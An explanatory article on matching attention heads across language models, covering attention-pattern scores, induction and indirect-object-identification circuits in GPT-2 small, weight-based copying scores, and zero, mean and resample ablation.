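# Matching attention heads across language models by attention pattern and ablation

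## What does it mean to say that a head in one model matches a head in another?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text as a series of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts which token comes next. Almost all current models are transformers, which are built from stacked layers. Within these layers, components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain, part by part, how a trained model gets from its input to its prediction. Their usual result is a circuit, a small set of components and connections that together perform a recognisable task.

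Circuits take a lot of work to establish, and the best-known ones come from small models, so researchers studying a new model would like to reuse earlier findings. They commonly score every head in the new model for an attention pattern that the known heads display, then ablate the highest-scoring heads and check where performance drops. If it drops on the expected task, they report that the new model has the same heads. But "the same head" can mean several things, and some are far easier to show than others.

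### What an attention head does

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes transformers in a way that much later work on circuits has adopted. At every token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which holds hundreds of numbers in small models and can hold tens of thousands in large ones. It starts as an encoding of the token. Each layer reads from it and adds to it, and after the last layer the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. The heads within a layer run independently and in parallel, and each adds its own output to the stream. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and interpretability researchers have studied heavily since, has 12 layers of 12 heads.

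A head has two separable halves. The QK circuit (for "query" and "key") sets where the head attends. At each token it computes a score for that token and for every earlier one, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The full table of weights, with one row per token, is the head's attention pattern. The OV circuit (for "output" and "value") sets what the head writes as a result. In notation close to that of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*:

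aᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ ( xᵢ · W_QK · xⱼᵀ / √d )

outputᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · xⱼ · W_OV

Here xᵢ is the residual-stream vector at token i, aᵢⱼ is the attention weight from token i to token j, and d is the number of dimensions in the head.

Suppose a toy model represents the tokens "Mary", "John" and "to" by the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). One head's QK matrix is zero except for a single 2, placed so that "to" scores 2 against "Mary" and 0 against "John" and itself. Without the scaling by √d, softmax gives "Mary" a weight of 0.787 and the other two tokens about 0.107 each. The head's OV matrix triples the first two numbers of a vector and sets the third to zero, so the head adds 0.787 × (3, 0, 0) + 0.107 × (0, 3, 0), or roughly (2.36, 0.32, 0), to the residual stream at "to". If the output stage treats the first number as the logit for "Mary" and the second as the logit for "John", the head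 raises the "Mary" logit by about 2.04 more than the "John" logit.

If we reverse the sign of the OV matrix, the head lowers the score of "Mary" by the same amount, but its attention pattern does not change at all. This can happen in real models. GPT-2 small has at least two heads that attend to the right answer and lower its score.

Heads in different layers can also work together. A head reads the residual stream, so what earlier heads wrote there can alter its queries (the current token's contribution to the attention score), its keys (the attended token's contribution) or its values (the information the head moves). Researchers call these three routes connections between heads.

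### Why a head's number does not carry over

Researchers label heads by layer and position, counting from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9. Heads with the same label in different models need not do the same work. An attention layer's output is a sum over its heads, and *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) gives a short proof that reordering the heads, along with their weights, leaves that sum unchanged. Two training runs can therefore produce the same set of heads in any order. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) makes the same point about models with identical architecture and training data. In some newer models, groups of heads share part of their weights. Heads in these models can be reordered only within their group, as *LEMON* (2026) notes, but their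 numbering within the group is just as arbitrary.

Layers, by contrast, run in sequence, so their order matters. But layer 9 is three-quarters of the way up a 12-layer model and less than a quarter of the way up a 40-layer one, so when models differ in depth, a layer's relative position is much more informative than its number.

Heads can't be matched by comparing their weights directly, because two heads with quite different weights can behave identically. Li and Shen show that one can multiply a head's query weights by any invertible matrix and undo the change in its key weights, and do the same with its value and output weights. Some position encodings limit which matrices can be used. One can also rotate the whole residual stream, provided every layer's weights rotate with it. Li and Shen, who want to merge separately trained models, first estimate this rotation and then compare the heads'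 QK and OV products. That is feasible for two models of the same shape, but it is much less obvious what to do when one model's residual stream is several times wider than the other's.

An attention pattern avoids these problems because it is a table of tokens against tokens, which has the same size and can be read the same way in any two models that tokenize the text the same way. That explains much of its appeal for finding matching heads. However, it records only the QK half of the head.

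### The induction circuit

Most of the heads that researchers look for in other models come from two circuits. The simpler one performs induction, which means it predicts that whatever followed a token last time will follow it again. If "Curie" followed "Marie" earlier in a text, an induction head raises the logit of "Curie" when "Marie" next appears.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by two properties, measured on a repeated sequence of random tokens. Prefix matching means that the head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token. Copying means that the head's output raises the logit of the attended token. Even this standard definition therefore requires more than an attention pattern, because copying is a property of the head's output.

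Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers, because the basic mechanism needs two heads in different layers. At "Curie", a previous-token head in an earlier layer attends one step back and copies information about "Marie" into the residual stream at that position. At the second "Marie", the induction head's QK circuit compares the current token with the previous-token information stored at earlier positions, which reaches the head through its keys. The information at "Curie" matches, so the head attends there, and its OV circuit copies "Curie".

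Olsson and colleagues also saw evidence in GPT-2 of a different mechanism that produces the same attention pattern. In this mechanism, the earlier head attends to a previous copy of the current token and retrieves that copy's position. The induction head shifts the position forward by one and attends to the token there, so the information now arrives through its queries. The two mechanisms are hard to tell apart from the induction head's attention alone. The earlier head is a previous-token head in the first mechanism, but in the second it is much closer to a duplicate-token head, which attends from a token to an earlier occurrence of the same token.

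### The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small

The larger circuit comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied indirect object identification, or IOI. The task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the right name, here "Mary". Over 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference (right minus wrong) of 3.56.

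A simple way to solve the task is to list the names so far, remove any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads in seven classes that carry out something like this procedure. In the table, S1 and S2 are the first and second "John", IO is "Mary" and END is the last token of the prompt. Wang and colleagues call heads with less clean attention "fuzzy".

| Class | Heads | Where it attends | What it passes on |
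|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | From the token after S1 back to S1 | Information about "John", to the keys of the induction heads |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 3.0; fuzzy: 0.10 | From S2 to S1 | The position of S1, to the S-inhibition heads |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9; fuzzy: 5.8, 5.9 | From S2 to the token after S1 | The position of S1, to the S-inhibition heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | From END to S2 | A signal to avoid "John", to the queries of the name-movers |
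| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | From END to the names, mostly IO | The name "Mary", to the output |
| Negative name-mover | 10.7, 11.10 | From END to the names, mostly IO | The same name with its sign reversed, to the output |
| Backup name-mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | From END to one or both names, depending on the head | Little, until someone removes the name-movers |

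When Wang and colleagues replaced the activity outside this circuit with averages, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference.

The S-inhibition heads send forward two signals, one for which name to avoid and one for which position to avoid. Wang and colleagues separated the two by feeding in these heads' outputs from altered sentences. The resulting logit difference was approximately 2.31 times the position signal plus 0.99 times the name signal, where each signal is +1 when intact and −1 when inverted. The position signal therefore has more than twice the effect of the name signal.

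The token after the first "John" is "went", so an induction head would normally promote "went" at the second "John", which doesn't help here. In the IOI circuit, the head's output instead marks where "John" appeared before. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this function differs from the one in the original account of induction heads, and they did not work out how it operates. So even within one model, a head with an induction attention pattern may have one role on repeated text and another on IOI.

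### From role to pattern, and from pattern to role

Wang and colleagues started from the model's output and worked backwards using path patching. This method reruns the model with one head's output replaced, along one chosen route, by its output on a sentence with unrelated names, and measures how far the logit difference moves. They tested every head's direct route to the logits and found that three heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) helped a great deal and two (10.7 and 11.10) hurt. They examined where the helpful heads attend only after this, and found an average attention weight of 0.59 on "Mary".

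The OV half was also checked by passing name tokens through each head's OV circuit and counting how often the same name came out among the top five predictions. It did so more than 95% of the time for the three name-movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The next steps used the same method. Path patching into the name-movers' queries identified the four S-inhibition heads. Path patching into the S-inhibition heads' values identified four more heads. Their attention patterns helped sort them, since two attend to S1 and two to the token after it. The result is a set of statements of the form "in GPT-2 small, the heads with this role show this pattern".

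Matching heads by attention pattern requires that a head with this pattern has this role. That doesn't follow from the converse, that heads with this role have this pattern, because other heads may have the pattern too. In GPT-2 small, the two negative name-movers attend just as the three name-movers do, and four of the backup heads attend in roughly the same way. So at least nine heads have name-mover attention, but only three of them do the name-mover's job when the model runs undisturbed.

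Searching by pattern seems to work better for other classes of head. Wang and colleagues ran the model on repeated random tokens and, for each pattern, ranked all 144 heads by how strongly they showed it. The two previous-token heads ranked first and second, so a search by pattern would have found them first. The duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the top three. The induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 were only among the top five, so taking all five would have included three other heads.

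A search by pattern can also miss heads that matter. Head 0.10 attends to repeated names in ordinary text and has a measurable effect on IOI, but it does not appear in the random-token ranking of duplicate-token heads. Wang and colleagues also took a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, and found a few heads that drive the output directly, as in GPT-2 small, but not all of them attend to the two names. Heads with the same role may therefore not show the same pattern, even in the next larger model of the same family.

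### Three strengths of match

Researchers can mean three things when they say that a head in a new model matches a known head. The weakest claim is that the new head shows the same attention pattern. A stronger claim is that removing it also hurts performance on the same task. The strongest is that it plays the same causal role through the same connections, receiving the same information from the same kinds of head and passing it to the same kinds of head.

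A shared attention pattern is stronger evidence that two heads match when the pattern is rare, and the most common pattern is almost no evidence. Many heads place most of their attention on the first token regardless of the text, which researchers call an attention sink. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, measured this in GPT-2 small on 40-token inputs. Tokens in the second half of the input gave 56% of their attention to the first position, averaged over all heads in layers 4 to 11. *Pattern-Based Matrix Analysis Under Permutations* (2026) compared every head of GPT-2 and two Qwen2.5 models with nine geometric templates. The sink-shaped template fit best in 67% to 80% of head-prompt pairs. In the largest of the three models, Qwen2.5-7B, the sink was on a token other than the first in a quarter of the passages.

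Two heads may therefore have very similar attention maps because both put most of their attention on a sink token. This similarity doesn't indicate a common mechanism either. Ran-Milo and colleagues traced the GPT-2 sink to three interacting components, but for each component, some other model has sinks without it.

An effect on the same task is better evidence, but it doesn't show that two heads do the same thing. Removing a name-mover and removing a negative name-mover both change the IOI score, but in opposite directions. Removing either an S-inhibition head or a duplicate-token head lowers the score, though these heads do different things at different points in the circuit. Some of the loss may also come from damage that has little to do with the task, so the comparison with removing other heads from the same layers matters.

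The term "the same task" is itself imprecise. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) extracted circuits separately for different variants of a task and found that a circuit from one variant often failed on another. In all three models it examined, some pairs of IOI variants had circuits that each failed to account for the model's behaviour on the other variant.

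Claiming that two heads play the same causal role also requires evidence that their connections match, which equal performance cannot provide. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-2 small with five models of the same design, whose training differed from one another's only in the random seed. All six models get IOI right at least 98.9% of the time. For each model, the researchers looked for the smallest set of heads that flips the model's choice in more than 90% of cases when their outputs at the last token are replaced with those from a sentence with the opposite answer. This set contained three heads in GPT-2 small and two in each of the other models.

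A difference of one head may not mean much, because a set of heads that succeeds 89% of the time counts as a failure and one that succeeds 91% of the time counts as a success. With the threshold at 95%, one model went from needing two heads to three and back during the second half of its training, while its accuracy hardly changed. Still, the five sibling models also differed at that threshold, with some needing two heads and some three. A new model's success at IOI is no reason to expect it to contain Wang and colleagues' circuit.

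Trott's *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* draws finer distinctions, listing five axes along which two components might correspond. The approach is borrowed from neurophysiologists, who compare cells across brains that are never wired identically. Functional correspondence means that both components meet the same functional criteria, wherever they are in their models. Trott's example is two circuits whose removal changes behaviour in similar ways. Relational correspondence concerns how a component interacts with others, as when an induction head depends on a previous-token head. A match on both of these axes comes close to the strongest of the three claims. The two mechanisms for induction in GPT-2 suggest how a head could match on the functional axis alone.

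Positional correspondence means that similar heads appear at a similar depth, for example halfway up every model. Developmental correspondence means that they appear at a similar point in training, for example after about two billion tokens. Both can make a proposed match more believable, but neither establishes what the head does. The list does not include a shared attention pattern. In his study of previous-token heads, Trott calls attention behaviour "necessary but not sufficient" for establishing their function. "Necessary" is fair for previous-token heads, because their name describes their attention, but it is less safe for name-movers, given what Wang and colleagues saw in GPT-2 medium.

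The last axis is configurational correspondence, which means that heads with the same function occupy the same region of weight space. This is hard to test for the same reasons that raw weights are hard to compare. Researchers have studied induction heads along the other four axes, but Trott knows of no one who has studied them along this one.

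## How is a head scored for each pattern?

A search for matching heads usually starts with a shared attention pattern, the weakest kind of match. To check hundreds of heads at once, researchers give each head a score for the pattern. They run the model on a set of inputs, record each head's table of attention weights, and average the weights in the cells where a head of the wanted type would attend. The heads with the highest averages become candidates.

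### Three scores from one repeated sequence

Wang and colleagues drew 100 tokens at random from GPT-2's vocabulary and repeated the sequence once, so tokens 101 to 200 are the same as tokens 1 to 100. On this input, each type of head attends a fixed distance back. A previous-token head attends one token back. In the second copy, a duplicate-token head attends 100 tokens back, to the same token in the first copy, and an induction head attends 99 tokens back, to the token after that one.

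Write N for the length of the first copy and a(i, j) for the attention weight from token i to token j. The scores are then:

previous-token score = average of a(i, i − 1), for i from 2 to 2N

duplicate-token score = average of a(i, i − N), for i from N + 1 to 2N

induction score = average of a(i, i − N + 1), for i from N + 1 to 2N − 1

Each score lies between 0 and 1. The induction formula follows *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026), which used 1,000 common tokens instead of the 100 random ones used here. The formula omits the final token because nothing follows that token's earlier occurrence within the first copy.

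Suppose the sequence is "lamp seven oak", repeated once, and an invented head has the attention pattern below. Each row shows where one token's attention goes.

| From | 1 lamp | 2 seven | 3 oak | 4 lamp | 5 seven | 6 oak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 lamp | 1.00 | | | | | |
| 2 seven | 0.90 | 0.10 | | | | |
| 3 oak | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | | | |
| 4 lamp | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | | |
| 5 seven | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.05 | |
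| 6 oak | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

- **Induction:** the second "lamp" gives 0.60 to the first "seven", and the second "seven" gives 0.70 to the first "oak". The average is 0.65.
- **Duplicate-token:** the second "lamp", "seven" and "oak" give 0.20, 0.05 and 0.10 to their earlier copies. The average is 0.12.
- **Previous-token:** tokens 2 to 6 give 0.90, 0.10, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05 to the token before them. The average is 0.24.

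This is clearly an induction head, but its previous-token score is higher than it should be. Most of that score comes from the cell for token 2, whose previous token is the first token, which this head uses as an attention sink. Without that cell, the score falls to 0.075. In a 200-token sequence, the same cell is one of 199 and has little effect on the score, which is one reason to use long sequences.

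### Why random tokens?

In ordinary text, a head may attend to an earlier word for many reasons, such as tracking names, the subject of a verb, or a topic. A random sequence removes nearly all of these, leaving only one useful regularity, which is that the second half repeats the first. The three patterns also fall on different cells, whereas they can overlap in a sentence where words recur at irregular intervals. Accidental repeats are rare, too. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so fewer than one in ten random sequences of 100 tokens would contain one.

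The drawback is that the scores miss heads that respond only to certain content. For example, head 0.10 of GPT-2 small picks out repeated names in ordinary text but can rarely do so here.

The exact design of the input also affects a head's score. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, used 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens in which a random pair of tokens A B appears once and A appears again as the last token. Xu measured only the last token's attention, so each sequence gave one measurement per head, whereas a fully repeated sequence gives dozens. When Xu labelled heads in one model at five different positions, 7 of 9 previous-token heads and 11 of 14 heads that attend to the current token kept their label at all five. The labels of the other 5 heads, about a fifth of the total, depended on the position.

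Even scores with the same formula may not be comparable between papers. Bajaj and colleagues scored four model families with seven to nine billion parameters and reported average induction scores, over all heads, from 0.26 in Qwen2.5-7B to 0.54 in the base version of Mistral-7B. If these scores are raw attention, the average head in Mistral-7B puts more than half its attention on the induction target, out of more than a thousand available tokens. That is hard to believe, and it would leave no distinct group of induction heads to find. Bajaj and colleagues may have rescaled the scores in a step their formula leaves out. Rescaling that kept the heads in order would not change which ones rank highest, but it would make a cut-off taken from these scores useless elsewhere.

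### Scores that need names

Random tokens cannot reveal a name-mover or an S-inhibition head, because both patterns depend on a sentence with two names. The relevant attention is all in one row of the table, the row for the last token (END). Wang and colleagues give only averages for this row: 0.59 on "Mary" for the name-movers and 0.51 on the second "John" for the S-inhibition heads. They set no cut-off for finding new heads, but someone searching a new model could turn the averages into scores like this:

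name-mover score = average of a(END, IO) − a(END, S1) − a(END, S2)

S-inhibition score = average of a(END, S2)

Subtracting the attention to "John" (S1 and S2) separates a head that selects the right name from one that attends to names in general. Two of the backup name-movers, 10.2 and 11.9, attend equally to "Mary" and the first "John", so they would score about zero or less.

These scores are less reliable than those from random tokens. Backup head 9.7 attends to the second "John", as an S-inhibition head does, but it writes to the output, with a negative sign. An S-inhibition score could not distinguish the two heads.

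A name-mover's score also depends on other heads. When Wang and colleagues disrupted the signal from the S-inhibition heads to the name-movers' queries, the name-movers shifted attention from "Mary" to the first "John". A head in a new model might therefore be able to move names but score badly because nothing earlier in the model directs its attention. The choice of sentence matters too, because if an extra sentence repeats "Mary", the S-inhibition heads attend to that mention as well as to the second "John".

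### What the copying score adds

The scores so far all concern the QK circuit, while a copying score tests the OV circuit. To compute it for names, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name token, just after the model's first MLP (the part of a layer that processes each token position separately). They multiplied it by the head's OV matrix, which gives the head's output when all its attention is on that token, and converted the result into logits. The copying score is the share of 1,000 samples in which the original name was among the five tokens with the highest logits.

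The name-movers pass this test easily, as described in the previous section. Wang and colleagues repeated the test on the two negative name-movers with the sign of the OV matrix reversed, and these heads scored 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. The copying score therefore distinguishes two groups of heads that look alike by attention. A later section covers how often attention patterns are misleading in this way.

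Wang and colleagues also checked that the two halves work together in the running model. Over 500 samples, a name-mover head's attention to a name had a correlation above 0.81 with how strongly its output pointed towards that name's logit.

The copying test for induction heads also uses repeated random tokens. It measures how far the head's output at each token points in the direction that raises the correct next token's logit. Heads 5.5 and 6.9, which rank in the top five by attention, are only in the top 20 by this measure. Most of the name-movers and their backups also raised the correct next token on random sequences, so testing for copying alone would include heads from another class. Requiring both the attention pattern and copying, as Olsson and colleagues' definition of an induction head does, gives a shorter and better list.

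### Absolute scores and selectivity ratios

An attention weight of 0.2 on a single token is unremarkable in a sequence of five tokens and striking in a sequence of a thousand. Xu therefore divides the attention on the target by a baseline, and gives this formula for the resulting selectivity:

selectivity = attention to the target positions ÷ (1 / (T − k))

T is the number of tokens in the context and k is the number of target positions. A selectivity of 50 means the target receives 50 times as much attention as it would if the head spread its attention evenly.

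Xu uses three thresholds. A head must score at least 30 times the baseline to receive a class label, 50 times to count as part of the induction circuit, and 100 times to count as part of the previous-token circuit. The threshold of 50 comes from Pythia 410M, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, where ablating every head above that threshold eliminated induction. Xu then applied it to other models.

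The printed formula can't have produced some of the selectivity values Xu reports. Attention cannot exceed 1, so the ratio cannot exceed T − k, which is 255 for one target in a 256-token sequence. But Xu reports 681 for an induction head and 27,776 for a previous-token head, both in a retrained copy of the GPT-2 architecture, and about 98 million for a previous-token head in Pythia 1B.

In an experiment on a much smaller model in the same paper, Xu divides by the measured average attention that the head gives to other positions. This average shrinks as the head concentrates on its target, so the ratio has no upper limit. Xu also switched to a more precise number format for some measurements on Pythia 1B because the baseline attention values were too small for the usual format. A fixed baseline of 1/255, or about 0.004, would not be too small, so the reported values almost certainly use measured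 attention.

The next table shows how this changes the thresholds for one target in a 256-token sequence. The last two columns both use measured attention, but the final one excludes the first token from the average and assumes the head gives 90% of its attention to that token.

| Threshold | Attention needed, printed formula | Attention needed, all other positions averaged | Attention needed, sink left out |
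|---|---|---|---|
| 30 times | 11.8% | 10.5% | 1.1% |
| 50 times | 19.6% | 16.4% | 1.6% |
| 100 times | 39.2% | 28.2% | 2.8% |

Xu's definition does not specify whether the average covers every other position or leaves out the attention sink. If it covers every other position, the thresholds become somewhat easier to pass and the ranking of heads stays the same. If it leaves out the sink, a head can qualify for the induction circuit with less than 2% of its attention on the induction target. That attention may still be useful, but no one would identify the head as an induction head from its attention map.

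Very high ratios also exaggerate small differences. Xu finds one outstanding previous-token head in each of three models, with selectivities of 23,634, 27,776 and 81,792. If the average covers all other positions, these heads put about 98.9%, 99.1% and 99.7% of their attention on the previous token.

The share of attention that a threshold represents also depends on the length of the input. By the printed formula, 50 times the baseline is about 20% of a head's attention in a 256-token sequence and 2.5% in a 2,000-token one. The IOI example sentence has 14 tokens, so no head could score above 13 on it, and a typical name-mover would score about 8. Applying these thresholds to IOI requires either the measured denominator or much lower cut-offs.

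### Noise floors and the choice of label

To see how high selectivity can get by chance, Xu also computed it for attention to 500 random positions, unrelated to induction, in each model and took the 99th percentile as a noise floor. Many more heads exceed this floor than exceed the threshold of 50. The table gives the numbers for three models with about a billion active parameters. OLMo and OLMoE come from the Allen Institute for AI, and OLMoE uses only some of its seven billion parameters on each token.

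| Model | Heads in total | Above the noise floor | At least 50 times baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 128 | 33 | 3 |
| OLMo 1B | 256 | 12 | 3 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 256 | 70 | 4 |

A score above the floor shows only that a head attends to the induction target more than to an arbitrary token. For a first pass, Xu suggests a cut-off of twice the baseline. This is above the floor in every model tested and keeps 21% to 38% of heads for closer study. Pythia 1B could therefore have 3 or 33 "induction heads", depending on whether the researcher wants a short list with few false candidates or a longer one that misses few induction heads.

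Researchers must also decide how to classify a head that shows several patterns. One option is to give each head only its highest-scoring class. Xu scores every head for six classes (induction, previous-token, duplicate-token, first-token, current-token and nearby tokens) and assigns the class with the highest selectivity, if that selectivity is at least 30. The alternative is to screen all heads for one class and keep every head above the threshold, even if it also shows other patterns.

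The choice matters because of attention sinks. In the three models above, best-class labelling assigns between 54% and 78% of heads to the first-token class, which can hide a second pattern. Head 11.14 of Pythia 410M has a selectivity of 287 for the first token and 124 for induction, so it is labelled a first-token head, yet ablating it alone halves the model's performance on induction. When Xu labelled 80 preselected heads of that model by best class, only one was labelled an induction head. Screening all 384 heads for induction, with a threshold of 50, found 11.

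The screen is the better choice for finding candidates in models with strong sinks. But it can make one head a candidate for several roles, so adding up the candidates for each role can count the same head more than once.

### How many heads pass in GPT-2 small itself?

GPT-2 small is a useful test because the causal roles of many of its heads are already known. The list of heads with high pattern scores is considerably longer than the list of heads in the IOI circuit, which suggests that some heads score high without having the expected role.

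Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, started from the 26 heads of the IOI circuit and recomputed the scores for all 144 heads. Many more heads scored high for the previous-token and induction patterns than for the duplicate-token pattern, so they took the ten highest-scoring heads for each of the first two patterns and labelled any that had no label yet. They also replaced head 0.10 with head 0.5 among the duplicate-token heads, because head 0.5 had the highest score.

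This brought the total to 36 labelled heads. The counts imply ten previous-token heads, compared with two in the IOI circuit, and six induction heads, compared with four. So at least four of the ten heads with the highest induction scores must already have had another IOI label. For example, the negative name-mover 10.7 also has a high induction score.

A top-ten rule always yields ten heads, however weak the tenth is, so these figures do not measure how many heads have each pattern. They show which heads a search by rank would return. Of ten previous-token candidates in GPT-2 small, eight would have no established role in IOI. These eight may well act as previous-token heads on other tasks, but the IOI circuit could not show that.

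A fixed threshold would let the number of heads vary, but the nearest available figure comes from Xu's retrained copy of the architecture. That model is the same size as GPT-2 small but has different training data and weights. Five of its 144 heads reach 50 times the baseline for induction.

### Scoring heads from their weights

A copying score does not require an attention pattern, so researchers can compute it for every head without running the model on any text. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, do this with a method called MAPS. It places the head's OV matrix between the model's embedding matrix E, which turns tokens into vectors, and its unembedding matrix U, which turns vectors into logits:

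M = E · W_OV · U

M has one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. The entry in row s and column t estimates how much the head raises the logit of t when it attends to s. To score a head for a relation, Elhelo and Geva list pairs of tokens that stand in that relation and count how often the second token is among the k highest entries in the first token's row:

MAPS score = share of pairs (s, t) for which t is among the top k entries in row s

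For name copying, each pair is a name and itself. With GPT-2's vocabulary, there are 132 names. Because k is 1, the name must rank first in the output. In most models, including GPT-2, Elhelo and Geva also pass the embeddings through the first MLP beforehand, much as Wang and colleagues did.

A head counts as name-copying if it scores at least 15%, which means about 20 of the 132 names. This threshold is low compared with the name-movers' scores, but random weights seldom reach it. Elhelo and Geva applied the method to random matrices with the same average and spread as the real ones, for all 20 relations they studied. In five of six models, no random matrix passed for any relation. In GPT-2 xl, the largest GPT-2 model, 5 random matrices passed, compared with 250 of the 1,200 real heads.

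In GPT-2 small, MAPS identifies all three name-movers and, with the sign reversed, both negative name-movers. It also finds 21 other name-copying heads. Six are backup name-movers, and Wang and colleagues assigned no role to the other 15. By this measure, 24 heads can copy names, which is a sixth of the model's heads.

The 15 extra heads do not seem to be errors. When Elhelo and Geva forced each head to attend only to a name, the heads' MAPS scores had a correlation of 0.94 with how often they promoted that name. Without this intervention, whether a head attends to the name varies with the prompt. Head 8.11, for example, has a MAPS score of 0.88, but after "This is a document about" and a name, it promotes the name in only 23% of cases. In a prompt that lists names, each followed by an arrow and the same name again, it does so in 92%.

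MAPS therefore finds heads that could copy a name if they attended to it, while an attention score finds heads that attend to a name and may or may not copy it. A head that scores highly on both would be a much stronger candidate than one that scores highly on only one, but the 8.11 example shows that attention has to be measured on the task of interest, because a head's behaviour on one prompt format is a poor guide to its behaviour on another.

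The method's counts also vary widely between models. It finds 71 name-copying heads in GPT-2 xl, 27 in Pythia 6.9B and only 3 in Llama-3.1 8B, even though Elhelo and Geva made the test easier to pass for the Llama models by setting k to 3. They did this because Llama's larger vocabulary has more tokens for the same word. A cut-off tuned on one model's vocabulary may not be equally strict on another's.

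### Labels carried to BLOOM and Qwen

Yamagiwa and colleagues wanted labelled heads so they could test a different use of weights, the projection kernel. It measures the overlap between the directions one head writes to and those a later head reads from, by adding up the squared cosines of the angles between the two sets. In GPT-2 small, the score ranges from 0 (no overlap) to 64 (complete overlap), and two random sets would score about 5.3. A high score suggests that two heads may be connected, but it does not identify what either head does.

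Yamagiwa and colleagues then tested BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, two small models with architectures unlike GPT-2's. They took the IOI head classes for these models from *The Same but Different* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a study of how multilingual models process different languages. They treated these labels, which were assigned without the projection kernel, as correct and checked whether pairs of heads with a high kernel value tend to include labelled heads.

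The kernel works to a limited extent. On a measure that combines precision and recall, where 1 is perfect, it averaged 0.395 in GPT-2 small, 0.268 in BLOOM and 0.251 in Qwen. It beat the other weight-based measures on average in all three models. A quarter of the heads in GPT-2 small have labels, so a random ranking would score about 0.25 there.

The kernel was worse at identifying heads of the same class. Yamagiwa and colleagues compared the same type of weights between heads, for example one head's query weights with another's, and checked whether the most similar pairs shared a label. The scores were 0.047 in GPT-2 small, 0.027 in BLOOM and 0.032 in Qwen. Very few pairs share a label, so a random ranking in GPT-2 small would score only about 0.001. Heads of the same class therefore do have something in common in their weights, but most of the pairs that the kernel ranks as similar are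 not in the same class, even within one model.

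## How does ablation test whether a candidate does the job?

Researchers test whether a model relies on a candidate head by ablating it. They run the model again with the head's output replaced and the model's weights unchanged, then measure what gets worse. The conclusion depends heavily on what they replace the output with and what they compare the damage to.

### Three replacements for a head's output

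Zero ablation replaces the head's output with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over a set of reference texts. Resample ablation replaces it with the head's output on a different input, chosen at random. In each case, the earlier layers run as before, but the later layers receive an altered residual stream.

Suppose a head adds 11 to one number in the residual stream when the right answer is "Mary" and 9 when it is "John", and the two answers are equally common. Only the difference between 11 and 9 carries information. The 10 in the middle is a constant that later layers have learned to expect. On a "Mary" sentence, the ablations have these effects:

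| Ablation | What the head adds | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | −11 |
| Mean | 10 | −1 |
| Resample | 11 or 9, equally often | 0 or −2 |

Zero ablation removes both the information and the constant, which here is ten times as large. Later layers then receive a value that did not occur in training, and the model may fail for that reason alone. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024), which credits this objection to the researcher Neel Nanda, used mean ablation instead. Mean-ablating the first-layer heads of a small transformer raised its mean squared error only from 0.0001 to 0.0002, so their outputs seem to depend little on the input. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) tried both methods when reducing models to the parts needed for one task. The reduced model had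 to keep more parts to perform well with zero ablation than with mean ablation.

Mean ablation keeps the constant, but the result depends on the reference texts. If the repeated name is in the same place in every reference sentence, the average still contains that position, so a head that passes on the position will look unimportant. The average can also be a value that the head never produces, like the 10 in the example. Mean ablation doesn't always separate important heads from others. In *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), performance fell from about 60 to about 50 whether the mean-ablated heads were a set linked to reasoning or a comparison set from the base model.

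Resample ablation uses only outputs that the head actually produces, but it can insert false information. In half of the draws above, the head signals "John" on a "Mary" sentence, so the measured damage includes the effect of the wrong signal as well as the loss of the right one. The result also varies from draw to draw. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) handles this by processing inputs in batches of 25 and replacing the head's output on each input with its output on another input in the batch. "Random ablation" can also mean replacing a head's output with the output of a different head, as in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025).

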